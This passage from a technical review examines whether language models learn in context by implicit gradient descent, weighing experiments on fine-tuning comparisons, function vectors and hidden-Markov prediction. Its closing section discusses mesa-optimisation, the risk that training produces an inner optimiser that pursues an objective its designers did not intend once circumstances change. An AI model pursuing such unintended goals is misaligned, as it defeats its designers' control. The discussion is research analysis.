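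Detecting unfamiliar prompts may help where wider training isn't possible. Hill and colleagues found that on familiar prompts, the hidden states before the readout vary mainly along the same two directions. They used this pattern to define a region that contained 94% of new prompts from the training subspace but only 19% of those from the other subspace. Flagging prompts outside the region would therefore catch about four in five unfamiliar prompts and wrongly flag about one in 18 familiar ones. For a model trained on the full space, which had learned to handle prompts from the other subspace, the corresponding region correctly included 93% of them.

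## What this suggests about large language models

Most of the transformers described so far were trained only on synthetic prompts, so training directly rewarded learning from examples. A large language model is trained to predict the next token of ordinary text, and its ability to use examples is a by-product. Even Zhang and Ma's RouteBench models, which receive numbers as text, were trained only on regression prompts.

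Regression also differs from many language tasks because the examples in a regression prompt contain nearly everything the model needs to answer. If a prompt lists countries with their capitals and ends with "Japan", the examples show that the answer should be a capital, but no fitting procedure could extract "Tokyo" from them. The model must have learned that fact in training. Results on regression may therefore describe only part of what a language model does with examples.

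### The claim that GPT fine-tunes itself

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argued that language models learn from a prompt by an implicit form of fine-tuning, which normally means training a finished model further on a particular task. Their argument starts from a linear layer with weights $W_0$. After gradient descent on examples with inputs $x_i'$, the layer computes

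$$(W_0 + \Delta W)\,x = W_0\,x + \sum_i e_i\,(x_i' \cdot x),$$

where $e_i$ is the error signal from example $i$, multiplied by the negative learning rate. The sum has the form of linear attention, with the error signals as values, the old inputs as keys and the new input as the query. Dai, Sun and colleagues read the equation in the opposite direction. On their reading, attention to the examples in a prompt changes the weights the model would otherwise apply to the query, and the attention values act as "meta-gradients".

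The derivation leaves out the softmax, as the paper acknowledges. It also doesn't show that the values are gradients of any error, since a sum of this form can be rewritten as a weight update whatever its values are. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, specially chosen weights turn each value into a prediction error, but in a language model the values are simply what the trained matrices produce from the example tokens.

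The case therefore rests on experiments. Dai, Sun and colleagues gave two GPT models up to 32 examples from each of six text-classification datasets and compared the effect with that of fine-tuning on the same examples. They fine-tuned only the matrices that produce keys and values, taking one step per example.

| Comparison of in-context learning with fine-tuning | 1.3 billion parameters | 2.7 billion parameters | Reference value |
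|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that in-context learning also made | 85.6% | 89.4% | None given |
| Similarity of the changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random changes |
| Similarity of attention within the query | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the examples | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 for random attention |

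A "correction" in the first row is a query that the model got wrong without examples and right after fine-tuning. The high percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because in-context learning was accurate overall. On SST2, a dataset of film-review sentences, the smaller model with examples made 91.8% of the corrections that fine-tuning made, but it was right on 92.7% of all queries.

The accuracies are evidence against a close match between in-context learning and fine-tuning. Averaged over the six datasets, the smaller model scored 55% without examples, 64% after fine-tuning and 76% with the examples in its prompt. If in-context learning were this kind of fine-tuning, the last two figures should be about the same.

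### Weak baselines and later layers

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found a flaw in the second measure. Dai, Sun and colleagues had scaled each attention output to length 1 before subtracting the output without examples. The scaling leaves part of the original output in both differences, so even unrelated changes look similar. Suppose two changes are perpendicular to the original output and to each other, and each is $\sqrt{3}$ times as long as the original output. Their similarity should be 0, but scaling raises it to 0.25, higher than either model's average in the table. Without the scaling, the smaller model's average fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

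They also ran the comparison on networks with random weights, which cannot learn from a prompt. On the five datasets where they report this test, the corrected similarity of attention outputs averaged 0.09 for both the trained and the untrained model. For changes in the attention scores, the trained model scored higher (0.22 against 0.15). The first measure therefore provides no evidence of anything the model learned, and the second provides only a little.

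Deutch and colleagues add an objection that doesn't depend on measurement. In ordinary fine-tuning, the update to a layer depends partly on the layers after it, because the error travels backwards from the output. A layer in a forward pass has no access to that information, because its output depends only on earlier layers. They tried a version of gradient descent in which each layer makes its own prediction and learns only from its own error. This raised the corrected similarity from 0.102 to 0.167, which is still low.

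### A model that could run an algorithm and one that does

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, separate two hypotheses that the debate had often mixed up. The first is that, for a given task, some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The second is that the two are equivalent in any model pretrained on natural data. Explicit constructions of such weights prove the first, and experiments show that training a network specifically on regression prompts can produce them. Neither result establishes the second hypothesis, which is the one about language models.

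One of their weaker arguments against the second hypothesis concerns sparsity. They calculate that the construction by von Oswald and colleagues would make more than 99.99% of the entries in LLaMA's query and key matrices zero, while the real matrices are much denser. But a network could store inputs and labels along rotated directions of its hidden state, and the same computation would then use dense matrices.

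The order of the examples gives a better argument against gradient descent. Full-batch gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, and its output probabilities varied more than those of copies fine-tuned with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, two methods that do depend on order. This rules out exact full-batch gradient descent but not an approximate version, because order can affect a GPT-style model's predictions whatever method it uses.

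The ten most probable next tokens after in-context learning and after fine-tuning overlapped less than the ten from two prompts with the same examples in a different order. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. With 8 examples, the fine-tuned model classified 42% of news articles and 49% of film-review sentences correctly, and with 512 it reached 69% and 75%.

These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that a language model in effect fine-tunes itself. They are much weaker evidence against the kind of gradient descent in the regression experiments, which adjusts the weights of a small linear rule represented in the hidden states. Shen and colleagues tried to test for this by fine-tuning only the value matrix of a single layer, but they note that they could not search every part of the network that might do this. Fine-tuning also changes the network's own parameters, so it is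 at best an indirect test for a rule that exists only in the activations.

### Context as a change to the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, returned to the idea of an implicit weight update and gave it an exact form that doesn't require linear attention. Let $a$ be the output of an attention layer at the query when the prompt has no examples, and $a_C$ the output when it does. The next operation in the MLP multiplies this output by a matrix $W$. The examples then have exactly the same effect on the result as leaving them out and adding

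$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

to the matrix. Multiplying $W + \Delta W$ by $a$ gives $W a_C$, as required. For example, let $W$ be the single row $(1, 1)$, and suppose that the examples change the attention output from $(2, 1)$ to $(3, 1)$, so the result changes from 3 to 4. The formula gives $\Delta W = (0.4, 0.2)$, and the new row $(1.4, 1.2)$ applied to the old output $(2, 1)$ also gives 4.

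The update has rank 1, so it changes the matrix along only one input direction, and it is the smallest change that works. Each query needs its own update, whereas a fine-tuned model applies the same new weights to every query.

Adding the examples one at a time gives a sequence of updates, which Dherin and colleagues write as steps of gradient descent. They acknowledge that this form proves little, because any sequence $W_{i+1} = W_i + G_i$ can be written as gradient descent on a loss chosen to have the slope $-G_i$, up to the step size. The result holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network, so it can't be used to distinguish models that learn from examples from those that don't.

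Evidence about learning has to come from what the updates do. Dherin and colleagues found that the implicit updates lowered the error in much the same way as fine-tuning on the same examples, and pointed in similar directions. They used small transformers trained on linear regression, where earlier work had already found solver-like behaviour. No one has yet tested whether the updates in a language model follow a comparable objective.

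### A compact code for the task

If a prompt mainly identifies the task for a language model, something inside the model should represent that task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found such a representation in models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. For each task, such as giving a word's opposite, they averaged each attention head's output over many prompts. They then ran the model on prompts whose labels had been shuffled to conceal the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the intact prompts. If this made the correct answer more probable, the head carried information about the task.

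In GPT-J, which has 448 attention heads, they selected the ten with the largest effect across tasks. The sum of these heads' average outputs for one task is its function vector. Adding this vector to a hidden state about a third of the way through the network made the model perform the task without a single example:

| Accuracy on six tasks | GPT-J (6 billion) | Llama 2 (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|
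| Query alone | 5.5% | 8.2% |
| Query alone, with function vector | 57.5% | 83.8% |
| Examples with shuffled labels | 39.1% | 52.3% |
| Shuffled labels, with function vector | 90.8% | 96.5% |

The test included only queries that the model answered correctly when it had ten intact examples, so the percentages measure how much of that ability the vector restores. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J's completions of "When I think of the word *x*, it usually means" included the correct opposite in 0.3% of cases without the vector and 67.7% with it.

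Adding the vector in a late layer had little effect, so the vector seems to start a computation that later layers carry out rather than contain the answer. The task vector that Gibson and colleagues traced in a small transformer is similar in this respect. The experiment is good evidence that language models select among functions they have already learned. It doesn't show that they select among estimators, because producing opposites is not a learning algorithm.

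Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested how much models rely on function-vector heads when the examples are present. In 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters, they disabled either the heads that contribute most to function vectors or the induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the same token. The two groups behave somewhat alike, so the decisive test excluded from each group the heads that scored highest on the measure for the other. Disabling function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two groups mattered about equally, so findings from small networks may not hold for larger ones.

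A head can also respond to the task but make the correct answer less likely. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three small Pythia models four labelled pairs of numbers and asked for the label of a fifth. In one version, the hidden rule was one of four, such as "A if the sum is above 7". Some of the task-sensitive heads supported the correct label, and others suppressed it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy in every setting, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In the smallest model, removing the supporting heads lowered the log-odds of the correct label by 0.25 nats, while removing the suppressing heads raised them by 0.29. Removing both groups from that model left the log-odds almost unchanged, so an experiment that only removed them together would have missed both effects.

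The heads' roles also depended on the task. One group of heads suppressed correct answers in the number task but supported them when the model had to produce opposites. The models were not good at inferring the rule. With all its heads in place, the smallest model chose the correct label out of two only 54.6% of the time, although four examples often fit more than one rule.

Some evidence suggests that a language model can weigh several possibilities at once. Yan and colleagues extended their work on task vectors to 12 pretrained models and found that information about the task was concentrated in the middle layers. In one instruction-tuned model, the hidden state could be described as a weighted average of vectors for different personas. As the prompt provided more evidence, the weights changed much as posterior probabilities would.

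### Which algorithm does a language model use on hidden Markov data?

Function vectors concern tasks whose answers the model has already learned. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) chose a task where knowledge from training text helps little, which makes it the closest counterpart to the regression experiments. Their prompts were sequences generated by hidden Markov models. Each of these moves at random among four hidden states, and each state emits visible symbols with its own probabilities. The language model receives only the symbols and must predict the next one.

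The researchers tested 12 models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and no fine-tuning. They used 75 kinds of process, combining five levels of randomness in the hidden states, five levels of noise in the symbols, and alphabets of 2, 4 or 8 symbols. For each kind they generated 4,096 sequences and examined the predictions after 4 to 4,096 symbols. They compared these predictions with the following methods:

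| Method | How it predicts the next symbol |
|---|---|
| Bigram | From the latest symbol alone |
| Linear n-gram | Fits a linear rule to the last $n$ symbols, each with its own contribution |
| Non-linear n-gram | Fits a linear rule with a separate input for every combination of the last $n$ symbols |
| Spectral | Combines the frequencies of single symbols, pairs and triples into a running estimate of the hidden state |
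| Baum–Welch | Repeatedly re-estimates the process's probabilities, given the number of hidden states |
| Oracle | Applies Bayes' rule with the true probabilities |

With four symbols and $n = 4$, the linear n-gram method has 16 inputs and the non-linear one has 256.

Dai, Gao and colleagues tried to match language models to methods by measuring the Hellinger distance between their predicted probabilities, which is zero when the predictions are identical. The language models' predictions generally approached the oracle's as the sequences grew longer. No single method matched the language models across all processes and lengths. The researchers could confidently rule out only Baum–Welch, because it predicted well from short sequences, whereas the language models improved gradually. The two n-gram methods and the spectral method remained possible matches.

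Dai, Gao and colleagues prove that transformers can carry out all three, which shows only that a language model could use them. They also examined what a one-layer transformer learned when trained on a single three-state process. It attended mainly to recent symbols, and its output weights were almost identical to those of the best linear n-gram predictor. But this network could store the process in its weights, while a language model has to infer the process from the prompt.

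To find out what a language model does, they examined Qwen-3-1.7B, which has 28 layers. They reduced the hidden states of each layer to a few main directions and trained linear probes to recover quantities that each method would compute, such as its current scores for the next symbol. Then they patched those quantities from one sequence into another and checked whether the model's prediction changed accordingly. They did this for two contrasting processes:

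- In the first, the hidden state changes slowly and the symbols are noisy, so good prediction requires combining evidence over many symbols.
- In the second, the hidden state changes quickly and the symbols are clear, so the latest symbol is nearly sufficient.

The probes could read the bigram prediction on both the noisy and the clear process. On the clear process, patching that prediction changed the model's output nearly as strongly as patching the oracle's estimate, and patching the linear n-gram or spectral prediction also worked well. On the noisy process, patching the bigram prediction had almost no effect. The linear n-gram prediction had the strongest effect of the three practical methods tested, and the language model's performance converged to that of the linear n-gram method after 64 symbols. The bigram and spectral methods still performed worse at 4,096 symbols.

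These experiments also give a clear case of information that probes can read but the model does not use. On the noisy process, probes could read the hidden-state estimate in the first three layers, but replacing the model's entire hidden state there did not change the prediction as expected. Probes could also read the estimate in OLMo-2-1B, which predicted poorly, but patching failed altogether.

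Dai, Gao and colleagues conclude that the model uses different representations for different processes. If they are right, this would be the most direct evidence so far of algorithm selection inside a pretrained language model. But a single n-gram method, fitted anew to each prompt, is a simpler explanation that could account for both results without switching algorithms. Fitted to the clear process, an n-gram rule would put nearly all its weight on the latest symbol and so make the same predictions as a bigram. All three methods come close to the oracle on that process, so patching any of them pushes the model towards nearly the same answer.

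Their experiments do not fully support their description of the method as "gradient-descent-like." The n-gram methods they tested included some fitted by gradient descent and one fitted by ridge regression. They probed the language model for the fitted weights and the resulting predictions, not for the successive steps of a solver. Like most of the regression experiments, the results therefore narrow down which estimator the model uses but do not show which solver computes it.

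### Naming an algorithm when asked

A language model can also select an algorithm in the everyday sense, by recommending one. Attia El Hili, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as In-Context Meta-Learners for Model and Hyperparameter Selection*, tested this by giving the model written summaries of datasets instead of the data itself. The model named a method and its settings. Separate software then trained that method, which made the final predictions. As in Rice's version of the problem, people chose the features and the candidate algorithms.

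In the first experiment, the model read a summary of two classes of points, giving their sizes, means and covariances, and chose one of eight ridge penalties from 0.0001 to 1,000. The prompt also contained up to 100 solved cases, each a summary with its best penalty. The researchers could calculate the exact error for every penalty, so they knew how much worse each choice was than the best one. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, only the largest, with 72 billion parameters, consistently beat two simple baselines: the geometric mean of the penalties in the solved cases, and a logistic regression on the summaries. Models with 7 to 32 billion parameters performed about as well as the baselines.

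In the second experiment, DeepSeek-R1 recommended ten configurations for each of 22 competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. The score is the percentage of competitors' submissions that the combined models beat.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ensembles from an extensive search | 77.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with solved cases from other competitions | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the summary alone | 70.4 |
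| Random choice among the configurations in the solved cases | 70.0 |
| Best conventional search limited to ten models | 65.7 |

Most of the lead over conventional search comes from starting with good configurations, since choosing among them at random already scores 70.0. Matching the recommendation to the dataset adds 2.7 points on average, but the results are uneven. On a competition about testing Mercedes cars, recommendations based on solved cases scored 17.8, against 35.3 for random choice. The published sample summary also includes the competition's name, so DeepSeek-R1 may have drawn on published solutions in its training data.

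DeepSeek-R1 also gave reasons for its recommendations, such as choosing the program CatBoost because the data had many categories. Such reasons can help a practitioner, but they do not show how the network processes examples. A model that recommends Lasso for a sparse dataset might still predict badly if given the same data as numbers in its prompt. Conversely, Garg and colleagues' transformer for sparse functions roughly matched Lasso but could not name any algorithm.

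### Mesa-optimisation and goals

The dispute over gradient descent attracted attention outside machine-learning theory partly because of the idea of mesa-optimisation. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through a set of possibilities for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training is an optimiser in this sense, searching through possible networks. If the network it finds is also an optimiser, that network is a mesa-optimiser, and its objective may differ from the one used in training. They worry that such a network could do well throughout training and then, in new circumstances, competently pursue an objective its designers did not want.

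Von Oswald and colleagues applied the term "mesa-optimisation" to transformers in *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers* (2023). They trained transformers to predict the next item in synthetic sequences, and described the computation inside them as gradient-based optimisation of an objective built from the sequence so far.

Whether in-context regression fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on the solver. A network whose layers lower the squared error step by step can be said to search through possible weight vectors, while one that computes the closed-form solution gives the same answers without searching. Researchers disagree about whether the solver counts as gradient descent even in small trained transformers, and the evidence about solvers in language models is weaker still.

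If a network does minimise squared error in its forward pass, its objective is to fit a rule to the numbers in one prompt. Nothing from that fit carries over to the next prompt. The network's only output is a prediction, and it can't improve the fit by changing the labels. The kind of goal that worries Hubinger and colleagues would concern the state of the world, persist across situations and guide a choice among actions. Regression experiments give the network no actions to choose from, so they can't reveal such a goal or rule one out.

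These experiments do support one premise of the argument, which is that training for accurate prediction can produce an inner procedure that nobody specified and that behaves unexpectedly on new data. For instance, a transformer trained on linear functions still fitted a nearly linear rule when the labels came from a quadratic one. Its poor predictions were estimation errors, not attempts to bring about a different outcome.

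Evidence against gradient descent in GPT models doesn't show that they lack goals. A language model that acts as an agent could pursue an aim by comparing plans in its written reasoning, whatever its layers do with a list of examples. To test for this, researchers need tasks in which the model can act, and in which they can block its usual route to a result and see whether it finds another.
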